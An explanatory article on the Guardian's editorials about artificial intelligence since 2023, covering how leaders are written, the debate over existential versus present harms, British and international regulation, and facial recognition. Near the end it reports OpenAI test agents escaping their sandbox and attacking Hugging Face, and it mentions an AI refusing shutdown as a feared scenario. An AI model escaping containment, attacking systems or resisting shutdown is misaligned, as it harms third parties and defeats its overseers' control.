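# The Guardian's editorials on artificial intelligence since 2023

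## What a Guardian leader is, and which ones deal with AI

The Guardian is a British daily newspaper with a mostly centre-left readership. Besides news reports and signed opinion articles, it publishes unsigned editorials that state the newspaper's own position. British journalists call these editorials leaders, and the Guardian starts the headline of each one with "The Guardian view on". Since 2023, several leaders have discussed how dangerous artificial intelligence is, what governments should do about it, and how it affects people's work.

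A leader is a few hundred words long and appears under a headline and a standfirst, a summary of one or two sentences. For many years leaders were almost the only comment in the paper apart from dispatches by foreign correspondents, according to a readers' editor's column on fact-checking (The Guardian, 2014). C. P. Scott, who edited the paper for 57 years from 1872, came into the office in the evenings to write the main leader, known as "the long". He used it to support women's suffrage and oppose the Boer War.

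### Who writes and approves the leaders

The fullest public account of how the Guardian produces its leaders dates from 2019, when its editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, apologised for a leader about the memoir of David Cameron, the former prime minister. Paul Chadwick, then the readers' editor, who deals with complaints against the paper, asked Viner how many people settle the Guardian view and who signs it off. He printed the reply in *How the Guardian is moving on from a misjudged editorial* (Chadwick, 2019). Viner explained that a team of colleagues writes the leaders and that they "agree themes and lines with me in advance". The articles then go through editing and production. Many people think the editor writes the leaders, but that had not been true at the Guardian for many years. The Cameron leader had appeared on a Sunday, when nobody senior enough saw it. Viner tightened the Sunday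 process, and from then on either the editor or the deputy editor would see every leader before it went online.

The author of a leader is anonymous, but someone takes responsibility for it. This was already the case in 1896, when a leader repeated a rumour that Lord Rosebery, the recently defeated prime minister, had traded peerages for party donations. Scott apologised to Rosebery in a letter, explaining that the leader had come in extremely late and the revision had been "unfortunately imperfect".

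A leader does not necessarily give the opinion of everyone at the paper. Chadwick wrote that readers may take an editorial for an institutional view, but that it need not be a collective or representative one. The Guardian comes closest to consulting its whole staff at general elections. *How the Guardian Lined Up Behind Starmer*, published by Novara Media, a left-wing outlet critical of the paper, reports that about 200 journalists met in June 2024 to discuss which party to endorse. All editorial staff could attend, a practice that Viner's predecessor, Alan Rusbridger, began in 2010. The debate informs but does not dictate the endorsement, which the leader writers write and Viner approves. Viner describes no such meeting for ordinary leaders.

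The chair in 2024 was Randeep Ramesh, the chief leader writer. The University of Sheffield's profile *Randeep Ramesh* describes the job as being "in charge of the paper's view of the issues of the day". Ramesh has also been a foreign correspondent, run the City desk and edited the paper's social affairs coverage.

Andrew Brown, a journalist who used to write Guardian leaders, remembers the work with affection but doubts that it had much effect. In his Church Times column, *Viewpoint with Andrew Brown*, he recalled reaching a collective view by talking with well-informed colleagues (Brown, 2025). In his account, leader writers pretended to advise ministers, but their real readers were people without power. The writers had to work with those people's prejudices and, over time, give them a continuous story in which the readers had been right all along. He estimated that only about twice as many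 people finished a leader on the web as read to the end of a post on a small Substack newsletter.

This is one former leader writer's rueful recollection, but it suggests some caution in reading the Guardian's leaders on AI. If they hold the same line for years, that may reflect conviction or a wish to keep faith with readers. Brown also thought leaders had the least chance of being heard on foreign policy, and this may apply to AI because the companies and officials who decide most about it are American.

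### Leaders and signed columns

The Guardian also publishes many opinion pieces that do not represent its own position. On 23 August 2026, for example, it ran *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders. Schneier and Sanders (2026) pointed out that the founders of both AI companies had feared what unrestrained corporate development would do with the technology. They argued that market incentives had then co-opted each company in turn, and proposed public ownership if investors turned away.

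That proposal is Schneier and Sanders's own. An editor who prints a column thinks it is worth reading, but may print one arguing the opposite a week later. If the same demand had appeared under the heading "The Guardian view on...", nationalisation would have become the newspaper's policy. Similarly, the AI researcher David Krueger's signed article of March 2026 on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, shows what Krueger thinks and what the Guardian considers worth publishing.

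### The Scott Trust and the paper's politics

The Scott Trust owns the Guardian through the Guardian Media Group. John Russell Scott, C. P. Scott's son, set up the trust in 1936, after his father and brother had died in quick succession and death duties threatened to force the closure or sale of the family's newspapers. Scott also wanted to protect the Guardian's liberal line from future proprietors. The trust became a limited company in 2008, and its constitution bars it from paying dividends, so no individual can profit from it.

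The trust appoints the editor and gives one instruction about policy, to continue it "on the same lines and in the same spirit as heretofore". It leaves editorial decisions to the editor, who also sits on its board. The board can remove an editor it judges is not serving the trust's purpose. Otherwise, the trust influences the paper through its choice of editor, which its rules describe as the main protection for independent journalism.

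So no proprietor with a technology fortune, or a grudge against one, decides what position the AI leaders take. The newspaper still has a stake, because its publisher has commercial interests in AI.

"The same lines" is a loose instruction. In 1992 the trust defined its object as a quality national newspaper "without party affiliation" and faithful to its liberal tradition, but that tradition has included very different positions. The early Manchester Guardian generally opposed workers' demands. When Parliament considered limiting factory hours in 1832, the paper objected that foreign competition would then destroy the cotton trade. Opponents of AI regulation now make much the same argument about China. C. P. Scott moved the paper towards a more radical liberalism. Another editor, A. P. Wadsworth, so disliked the Labour left that in 1951 the paper encouraged its readers to vote Conservative.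 A reader who knows that the Guardian is centre-left can make a fair guess at its view of Silicon Valley, but not at what it would say about human extinction or licensing AI models.

### The leaders of 2018 and 2021

Three earlier leaders show where the paper stood on AI before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The first, in April 2018, discussed a report on AI by a House of Lords committee. The peers had proposed a voluntary code of ethics and advised against a general AI law at that stage, preferring to rely on existing regulators. The Guardian stressed that people are responsible for the results of AI because they guide what machines learn and what the machines do with it.

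Two months later, in June 2018, The Guardian developed this into a fuller argument in *The Guardian view on the ethics of AI*. The paper was more worried about Dr Frankenstein than about his monster. Google had just issued principles for its use of AI, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon. The paper argued that the people who work for companies keep maintaining and adjusting AI systems after switching them on, so there is always somebody whom others can put under ethical pressure and hold responsible. Questions about the ethics of AI therefore become "questions about the ethics of the people who make it" and of the purposes they have for it.

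The argument is strongest when a developer keeps possession of its system. It is weaker when the developer publishes a model for anyone to download and alter, because its involvement may end at publication. Being responsible for a machine also doesn't mean being able to control it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the BBC's annual Reith lectures in 2021 and spoke about the control of AI. He worries about machines that pursue a fixed objective very capably. People are bad at writing down everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out, and the more capable the machine, the more damage the omission can do. Russell would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. In December 2021 the Guardian published a leader about the lectures and drew the political conclusion that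 AI should be regulated before it is too late.

The 2018 and 2021 leaders are compatible up to a point. In Russell's account people still choose the objective, so the blame stays with the maker, as it does with Dr Frankenstein. But the idea of "too late" is new in 2021. If the makers can always adjust the system, as the June 2018 leader said, they can always correct a mistake. A deadline only makes sense if they might lose that ability. By the end of 2021 the Guardian had endorsed two ideas that are in tension, one about how companies behave now and the other about a future loss of control.

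### The AI leaders from 2023 to 2026

The leaders on AI follow the news. In spring 2023, The Guardian (2023) wrote about regulation after the release of new text and image generators, including ChatGPT-4 and Midjourney. In January 2025, The Guardian (2025) responded to the plans of Keir Starmer's Labour government. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, prompted another leader that September (The Guardian, 2025). The Guardian (2026) wrote about the AI companies after members of their safety staff left.

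| Date | Title, up to the colon | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2023 | The Guardian view on regulating AI | New generative models |
| January 2025 | The Guardian view on AI and public services | Starmer's AI plans |
| 28 September 2025 | The Guardian view on AI and jobs | TUC manifesto |
| 15 February 2026 | The Guardian view on AI | Departures of safety staff |

The table is a partial list. It has no leader from 2024 or after February 2026, probably because the search missed some, since a newspaper that comments on the news every day is unlikely to have ignored AI for so long. The four rows therefore cannot show whether the Guardian wrote about AI more often over time.

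The form of the leaders also limits what a reader can infer from them. A leader of a few hundred words on a union manifesto has little room to discuss human extinction, so omitting it would not mean that the paper had stopped worrying about it. A change of tone between two leaders may only mean that different members of the team wrote them. A change in what the paper asks governments to do is better evidence that its view has changed, because the writers agree the paper's position with the editor beforehand. The last two leaders in the table both appeared on a Sunday, and Viner had tightened Sunday's checks in 2019.

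However, a senior editor's approval does not guarantee that a leader's facts are correct. The readers' editor's 2014 column began with a reader's complaint about how evidence in the leaders was checked, and cited a leader on Russia's veto that drew critical letters the next day. A leader is good evidence of the Guardian's position on AI, but its factual claims about the technology need checking against other sources.

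## Existential risk and present harms

Companies were competing for profit to put AI into everyday life when The Guardian (2023) published *The Guardian view on ChatGPT search* on 10 February 2023. The newspaper feared that people would rely on chatbots too much, "eroding the practices on which their comprehension depends". People using an ordinary search engine have to compare pages and decide which to believe, but they get less practice in judging when a chatbot gives them one fluent answer. This harm is slow and hard to measure. It has something in common with the feared loss of control over AI, because people who no longer understand a subject cannot check what a machine tells them about it.

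Two months later, the Guardian addressed larger dangers in an April leader, shortly after more than 1,000 experts signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The leader treated the letter as a sign of alarm within the industry and argued that governments should act instead of trusting developers. But it also complained, as critics of the letter had, that a focus on "apocalyptic scenarios", such as an AI that refuses to shut down or threatens human existence, "overlooks the pressing ethical challenges that are already evident".

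The editorial, which had opened by warning of vast job losses, then listed other harms. It said that fake articles and citations of nonexistent articles were circulating online, and that false claims by AI might end up in court. Faulty and unaccountable automated decisions were likely to entrench discrimination and inequality. Creative workers might lose their living to technology whose makers had scraped their past work without credit or payment.

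Only some of these harms were "already evident" in April 2023. The fake articles and the scraping had happened, but the paper used "may" or "likely" when it wrote about the courts, discrimination and lost livelihoods. So it was partly comparing one group of forecasts with another, and it preferred the nearer and more certain ones.

### The distraction argument

The Guardian gave this complaint a single sentence. As a full argument, it needs three premises:

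1. The public and politicians have a limited amount of attention to give to AI.
2. Talk of catastrophe uses up attention that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Governments and companies do less about harms that get less attention.

If all three are true, talk of catastrophe hurts the people whom AI is harming now.

Attention is limited, but worries about AI compete for it with many other subjects, not only with each other. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman complains that no major news site put Anthropic's hacking model Mythos on its front page the day it was announced. He says the Guardian gave more prominence to a Vogue cover with Anna Wintour and Meryl Streep. Attention to AI can also grow, since a reader frightened by a story about extinction may go on to read about discrimination.

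In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that worry about existential risk displaces worry about present harms. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, none of whom took part twice. The February survey had 3,000 American participants, the May survey 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June survey 4,800 Americans.

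Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

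The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows what happened to them. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

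| Rating of immediate harms | Survey | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes run against the distraction argument, although only one is statistically clear. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in May, narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger June survey. However, only the May survey included British participants, so the June result does not settle how British readers would respond.

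Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction.

This is good evidence about what people worry about, at least in the minutes after reading a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while a minister with time for one bill or a newspaper with space for one editorial has to choose.

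In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan argues that governments have made the wrong choice. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models. Britain built its Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, around extreme risks. O'Sullivan adds that protections for workers and limits on algorithmic surveillance still depend on inadequate laws.

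These examples show that governments have taken catastrophe seriously, but not that they would otherwise have passed stronger laws for workers. The neglect may have other causes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. Regulation would affect his company, so he is not a neutral observer. But if he is right, enthusiasm for AI is now a bigger obstacle to dealing with present harms than fear of extinction is.

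Another reason for a newspaper to write about present harms is that they may concern readers more than extinction does. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. It also reports, from message tests on 1,063 respondents, that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. On this view, talk of extinction does little harm to other causes, but it is a poor way to win support for regulation.

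### Whether the same rules can deal with both

Even if attention is scarce, the two kinds of danger need not compete if the same measures reduce both. The philosopher Huw Price makes this argument in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), replying to a 2023 editorial in the scientific journal Nature that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that regulation has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, and that decisions made now may restrict later choices. Gilardi took a similar view in the University of Zurich's announcement of the survey results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that public debate should not be "either-or".

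Some rules clearly would serve both purposes. If developers had to let outsiders test a model before release, the testers could look for both discriminatory decisions and dangerous abilities. Other rules would serve only one purpose. Paying artists for the use of their work does nothing to keep AI under control, and a rule that applies only to the largest models will miss a small program that wrongly refuses people welfare benefits. So the reply weakens the distraction argument without removing the need to set priorities.

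Price's main objection is that anyone who wants to set aside the existential risk from AI needs very strong grounds. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. As a rough upper limit for a risk to the whole species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5 per cent, which is 500,000 times higher. The survey collected guesses, and Price accepts that such estimates are imprecise and disputed, but thinks that decision-makers have nothing better to work with.

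The Guardian offered no such grounds in April 2023, but it was milder than Nature, which had called talk of existential risk "fearmongering". Price's principle covers only when people should take a danger seriously, so the Guardian could accept the principle and still write mostly about discrimination and jobs, provided that it did not treat the larger danger as a fantasy.

### Credible risks and self-interested warnings

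By November 2023, when the British government held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Guardian was comparing AI with nuclear energy and writing of a "credible risk of existential calamity". The comparison fits badly with the argument that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. Few people would say that planning for a reactor meltdown distracts from protecting the plant's workers against everyday radiation, and the same inspectors can handle both.

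The February 2026 editorial, which linked safety staff leaving to the pursuit of profit, was more guarded. The Guardian allowed that many warnings about AI might be "hazy or naive", or might serve the interests of those making them, but thought some deserved attention. Amodei has also complained about the quality of the warnings, writing that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023–2024 and used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction.

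Several critics think the self-interest goes much deeper. O'Sullivan points out that those who warn most loudly about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at every kind of thinking, are often building it. O'Sullivan argues that the warnings attract investment, because a company that may be making humanity's last invention does not have to justify itself with ordinary profits. O'Sullivan adds that they let the company's executives pose as reluctant guardians who need money, freedom from regulation and the power to decide. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry has imposed. *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), a column in the New Republic, notes that companies like Anthropic regularly issue warnings and then take in tens of billions of dollars.

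This explains why a company might exaggerate, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why employees would warn against their own employer. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who remained at the company as leader of its alignment science team, confirmed that people there "really do earnestly believe" that AI could be lethal. A day later, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter that July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. People who wanted the government to leave them alone would be unlikely to make that request.

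Sincere people can be wrong, and a company can profit from a true warning. Price treats attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm as irrelevant, unless those motives affect how far others should believe them. With AI, they do to some extent, because companies hold models that outsiders cannot examine, and the public often has only the companies' word for what the models can do. That is a reason to want independent tests, not to assume the danger is invented. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *Expert Comment* that since companies say their own technology may threaten humanity, the public that funds it should demand more from them than promises of economic growth.

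### Claude Mythos

The Guardian had to judge one of these warnings in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. In a leader on 23 April, The Guardian (2026) asked who controls the internet "when AI finds every flaw". Anthropic claimed that Mythos could find "zero-day" flaws, which are weaknesses in software unknown to its makers, and could write the code to exploit them without human help. In principle, it could combine several flaws to take over major operating systems and web browsers. The newspaper compared Mythos to a burglar who can enter any building, unlock every door and empty every safe.

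Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives examples from Anthropic's announcement: Mythos had found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system and turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks.

The Guardian took the danger from Anthropic's Mythos model seriously but thought the company's publicity had shaped the narrative as much as the technology had. Researchers had achieved similar things with large numbers of smaller, cheaper models. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had used Mythos to find ten times more flaws than before and had then fixed them, but a human could have spotted every one. In the paper's view, the model changed the speed, cost and scale of the search, which turned "a latent weakness into a systemic risk".

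These doubts make Mythos look less like a breakthrough without making the situation safer. If cheaper models can do the same work, keeping Mythos from the public protects people less than Anthropic implied in its announcement.

In this leader, the Guardian states its worries about control more clearly than what it wants done. Anthropic had named 40 organisations, all American, as partners that would repair their software before attackers could exploit it. (Schneier on Security puts the number with access at roughly 50.) Outside the United States, Anthropic had shared the model only with Britain, where the AI Security Institute could test it. Reports that week of unauthorised access led the Guardian to ask whether anyone should trust a private company with such a capability. It also questioned whether private firms should control risks to critical infrastructure. It pointed to the lack of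 a framework for international coordination on cybersecurity, but did not propose that a government take over. Without such a framework, it feared, the internet would split into rival alliances, each repairing its own systems and not fully trusting any of the others.

The editorial does not mention extinction, but an attack on banks and operating systems around the world would be far larger than the harms listed in April 2023. Mythos therefore fits neither side of the contrast the paper drew then. The Guardian responded by asking who holds the technology and who answers for it, much as it had in 2018, when it worried more about Dr Frankenstein than about his monster.

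### A change of mind or of emphasis

None of these editorials flatly contradicts another. In April 2023 the Guardian objected to a focus on catastrophe without saying that catastrophe was impossible, and a person can find a risk credible while thinking that others talk about it too much. The paper had already endorsed Stuart Russell's concern about losing control of AI in December 2021, so its concern in November 2023 was not new. The occasions also explain some of the difference. In April the paper was responding to a letter whose critics had just made the distraction argument, and in November governments were meeting to discuss AI safety.

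The change is therefore mostly in emphasis. But by calling the risk "credible" in November 2023, The Guardian took a position on whether it was real, which it had avoided doing in April. In its February 2026 editorial, the paper kept that position but was more selective about whom to believe.

Events have also made the contrast the Guardian drew in April 2023 harder to maintain. The newspaper then counted an AI that refuses to shut down among the "apocalyptic scenarios". The Week's *Rogue AI* recounts that on 11 July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, and carried out tens of thousands of actions to break into its systems. Hugging Face stopped the attack and alerted the authorities. Days later OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own and that a test had gone badly wrong. The agents had escaped the sandbox, a closed environment that OpenAI had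 set up to contain them.

A search found no Guardian editorial on the break-in or superintelligence, but the paper published a signed column on the break-in by Shakeel Hashim, editor of Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI. According to AInauten News, Hashim argued that there seem to be no reliable ways to curb extremely powerful AI systems.

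## Regulation, summits and British policy

The Guardian wants governments to regulate AI companies by law. It first made the case at length on 7 April 2023 in *The Guardian view on regulating AI*, a few days after the British government published a white paper setting out its plans for AI regulation.

The Guardian argued that developers could not police themselves because they were racing to outdo each other. A company that delays a product to make it safer can lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. The paper therefore thought OpenAI was unlikely to accept voluntary restraints "spurned by competitors". A law avoids this problem because it restrains every company at once. The paper also noted that big technology companies had been cutting their ethics staff while expressing concern about AI.

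Governments face a similar problem, since a country that regulates alone may lose investment to one that doesn't. The Guardian argued that Britain had little to gain from leading "a race to the bottom", which would probably enrich entrepreneurs and investors while the rest of society bore the costs, but it gave no figures. A country can also make foreign companies obey its rules as a condition of doing business there. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) describes how companies conform to strict European rules to reach the EU's huge market. Britain's market is smaller, but The Guardian pointed out in an August 2025 leader on Britain's AI strategy that the Online Safety Act had imposed national rules on global platforms, notably porn sites.

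The Guardian complained that the white paper gave regulators no new powers and no money. Existing bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive, which the paper called "overtasked and underfunded", had 12 months to write guidance on AI. The complaint about money is stronger, because even if existing law already covered most abuses of AI, as ministers said, a regulator without enough staff could not enforce it.

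In this editorial, the Guardian was less sure what to do about open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. It said these systems might balance the power of large companies, but would make threats to public security much harder to deal with. A government can inspect a handful of companies more easily than thousands of anonymous users.

### The Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. That week, *The Guardian view on AI regulation* (The Guardian, 2023) called the threat from AI "too grave" for Sunak's light-touch approach, which relied on existing regulators and voluntary commitments from companies. It noted that AI can spread great power at relatively low cost, whereas nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to acquire. It also said that Sunak's fear of stifling innovation made him slow to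 tackle problems that Washington and Brussels were already addressing.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He conceded that the declaration signed by 28 governments was thin on detail, but argued that without this summit there would have been none, because no other country had competed to host it. He added that it brought China into the discussion and set up further meetings, and that bureaucracies need deadlines. He also argued that the summit may have prompted Washington to publish its own AI policy on the eve of the event, a move that critics said had upstaged Sunak.

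Later events support some of this. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Britain has since brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with advisers nominated by over 30 governments. Carnegie also credits Britain's AI Security Institute, which Sunak founded as the AI Safety Institute, with helping to develop an industry of more than 12,500 people who check AI systems. Anthropic's decision to let the institute test Mythos suggests that the institute's expertise has some value.

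The Guardian could accept all of this and still object to the lack of rules in Britain. The Independent's editorial *The AI summit was a good first step* (2023) called the declaration a diplomatic breakthrough, but it also saw little sign of British regulators doing much about abuses that were already apparent. An institute that tests models can find dangers, but it needs legal powers if a developer refuses to give it access or to fix what it finds.

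Martin's essay also contains an argument for part of the light-touch approach. Martin thinks AI poses largely separate problems, with labour-market disruption needing completely different measures from disinformation or military AI. If so, specialist regulators may handle these problems better than a single AI authority. However, Martin also wants the people who make and run insecure systems to be liable for them, which would require legislation.

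### Washington, Brussels and Paris

The Guardian's comparison with Washington soon went out of date. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In an April 2026 editorial on protests against American datacentres, The Guardian (2026) said Trump had adopted the deregulated approach that his Silicon Valley backers demanded.

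The Guardian had reason to foresee the cancellation of Biden's order. In April 2023 it noted that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI legislation under way. One president can cancel another's order without asking Congress, so Biden's order was a poor model for binding rules, and its cancellation strengthens the paper's case for putting them in legislation.

In April 2023 the Guardian praised the EU for pressing ahead with an AI Act that would prohibit some systems and allow significant penalties. The act became law in 2024. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The EU is still ahead of Britain, which has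 no general AI law, but by less than the Guardian's comparison implied.

Britain moved closer to Washington at the Paris summit in February 2025, when both countries refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 others signed. The refusal is weak evidence that Britain had turned against strict rules, because the statement would not have bound any company. The British government also objected that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little to address national security, and a supporter of strict rules could have made the same objections.

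In the standfirst of its February 2026 leader on the departures of safety staff, the Guardian urged governments to regulate AI companies "before the tech becomes too big to fail", a phrase from the banking crisis for firms whose collapse a government dare not allow. The paper had feared in 2023 that the technology would develop faster than the law, and now it also feared that the companies would become too important to the economy for any government to confront.

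### Starmer's plans

Keir Starmer's government wanted Britain to build AI as well as regulate it. In January 2025, *The Guardian view on AI and public services* supported the plan to expand publicly owned computing power, partly to avoid leaving control to the United States and China. It also said a new AI growth zone in Oxfordshire made sense as industrial policy. But it warned that ministers "must not become boosters" for an industry that does harm as well as good.

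Ministers who have promised growth from AI have a reason to play down its faults, and by August 2025 the Guardian thought they were doing so. It judged the government's strategy "long on rhetoric". Ministers were saying that AI could save £45bn across the public sector, and the technology secretary was promoting AI-written discharge letters for hospital patients.

Public services can use AI without boosting the companies that sell it. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) cites work in Greater Manchester as proof that digital technology can modernise services. Public funding has also grown. UKTN's *The UK’s AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) reports a £500m Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April 2026, and a further £2bn for AI and quantum technology. The Guardian's January leader supports such spending, but the more the state invests in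 AI companies, the more it stands to lose by regulating them strictly.

### Facial recognition

The Guardian made its most specific demands on 7 May 2026, in *The Guardian view on facial recognition technology*. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police or a shop want to find. A High Court challenge to police use of the technology had failed the month before, and the policing minister, Sarah Jones, had said law-abiding people had "nothing to fear".

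The Guardian (2026) disagreed. Home Office tests had shown that the facial recognition software wrongly matched black and Asian faces more often than others. The paper said redress urgently needed to improve for people whom police or private security guards misidentify. It also wanted proof that the racial bias had gone. It called on ministers to answer a whistleblower who knew of up to 15 cases in which security employees had maliciously put innocent people on watchlists.

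Better software would not stop a guard with a grudge from adding an innocent customer to a watchlist, and a more accurate camera would find that customer more reliably. Preventing this takes rules about who may add names and someone to check the lists. Oversight was weak even for the police. A planned audit of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition had not gone ahead and had no new date.

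The demand about bias is harder to apply. No test can show that error rates are exactly equal across groups, so a regulator would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. The Guardian did not suggest a limit or say whether police should switch the cameras off until the software passes.

It also reported that William Webster, the biometrics watchdog for England and Wales, and Brian Plastow, his Scottish counterpart, wanted new rules and a new regulator. Both thought the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was inadequate for the job. The paper used their warning to support its case but did not itself demand a new regulator.

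### What the leaders ask for

The editorials explain what is wrong with British policy more clearly than what should replace it. The table lists the main measures they raise.

| Measure | What the Guardian wrote | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| New powers | Criticised their absence from the white paper (April 2023) | Which powers, and for whom |
| Money for regulators | Called existing bodies underfunded (April 2023) | How much |
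| Bans and penalties | Cited the EU's plans with approval (April 2023) | Which systems Britain should ban, and the size of fines |
| New regulator | Reported two watchdogs' call for one (May 2026) | Whether it agreed |
| Redress | Demanded a better system urgently (May 2026) | Who would run it, and any compensation |
| Public computing | Supported its expansion (January 2025) | How to keep investment from weakening regulation |

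Neither the April 2023 leader nor the May 2026 one mentions licensing, which would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Licensing would be the most direct way to stop a dangerous model before it causes harm, whereas redress helps people only afterwards.

A reader could agree with every Guardian leader on AI and still be for or against licensing. A newspaper can reasonably leave the drafting of laws to Parliament, but some disputes about AI regulation are about the details of those laws.

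### The fear of stifling AI

The Spectator, a conservative weekly, took the opposite side in June 2023 in *Don’t stifle AI* (2023), also an unsigned editorial. The magazine accepted that there were reasons to worry about AI and supported rules on deepfakes and other systems that manipulate people, but it feared that panic would lead to much broader rules. It recalled that a quarter of a century earlier, public anxiety about genetically modified food had led to regulation that caused a promising British industry to wither. The industry grew abroad anyway, and British people now eat its products every day.

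The objection that regulation drives AI companies abroad applies less to rules on using AI in Britain than to rules on developing it. A company might move its laboratory abroad to escape a British licensing scheme, but a supermarket needs cameras in Leeds to monitor its customers there. The Guardian's demands on facial recognition concern use, so they would prompt few developers to leave Britain.

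The Spectator also suspected the motives of AI executives who asked for regulation. Industries often capture their regulators, and large companies may welcome rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. In April 2023 the Guardian had cited the US Chamber of Commerce's call for legislation as a sign of how strong the case was, since the chamber usually opposes regulation. By the Spectator's reasoning, the chamber may have wanted legislation because it would favour large companies.

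The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to give regulators enough money and expertise to work without the industry's help, as The Guardian wanted, and to exempt small firms from the heaviest duties. The Spectator's description of the industry is also out of date. It wrote that AI did not need vast capital and that small start-ups dominated the sector. By April 2026 The Guardian was citing an estimate that investment in datacentres would reach $710bn that year, driven by giants such as Amazon and Microsoft.

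The magazine's best point came from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who said that an AI regulator would need many rules "that we don’t know how to write right now". The EU's delay partly supports this, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. This is a serious difficulty for general rules about how a powerful model may behave, but a poor excuse for inaction on watchlists, where officials already know whom they want to protect and from what.

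By February 2026 The Spectator sounded more worried. *How to fight the AI revolution* (2026) opened with a paragraph by ChatGPT, which wrote that Britain was "not nearly ready" for the change. The article agreed that the effects would be seismic.

### Whether the law really lags behind

The Guardian's April 2023 leader opened with the image of a horse that had bolted and was halfway down the road. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm quote that opening in *How the State Built This AI Moment*, published in The New Atlantis that summer, as an example of the "law-lag narrative". The social scientist Sheila Jasanoff uses that term for the idea that technology advances while governments struggle to catch up. Doezema and Frahm disagree with this account. They argue that governments created both the technology and the conditions in which it developed.

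Governments have published national AI strategies since at least 2017, and Britain offers tax breaks to AI companies. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140m for seven new AI research institutes. Even official efforts to restrain AI gave the industry a large role. At least 26 of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI had ties to big technology companies. The European Commission presented its AI Act partly as a way to encourage businesses to develop AI, and the first draft left out general-purpose systems, the kind behind ChatGPT.

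Doezema and Frahm think that people who describe the law as lagging behind AI overlook a choice, because they treat AI as something that advances on its own. If governments are paying for it, the public can ask not only how to control AI but also whether it wants AI in schools or policing at all, and whether the money should go elsewhere.

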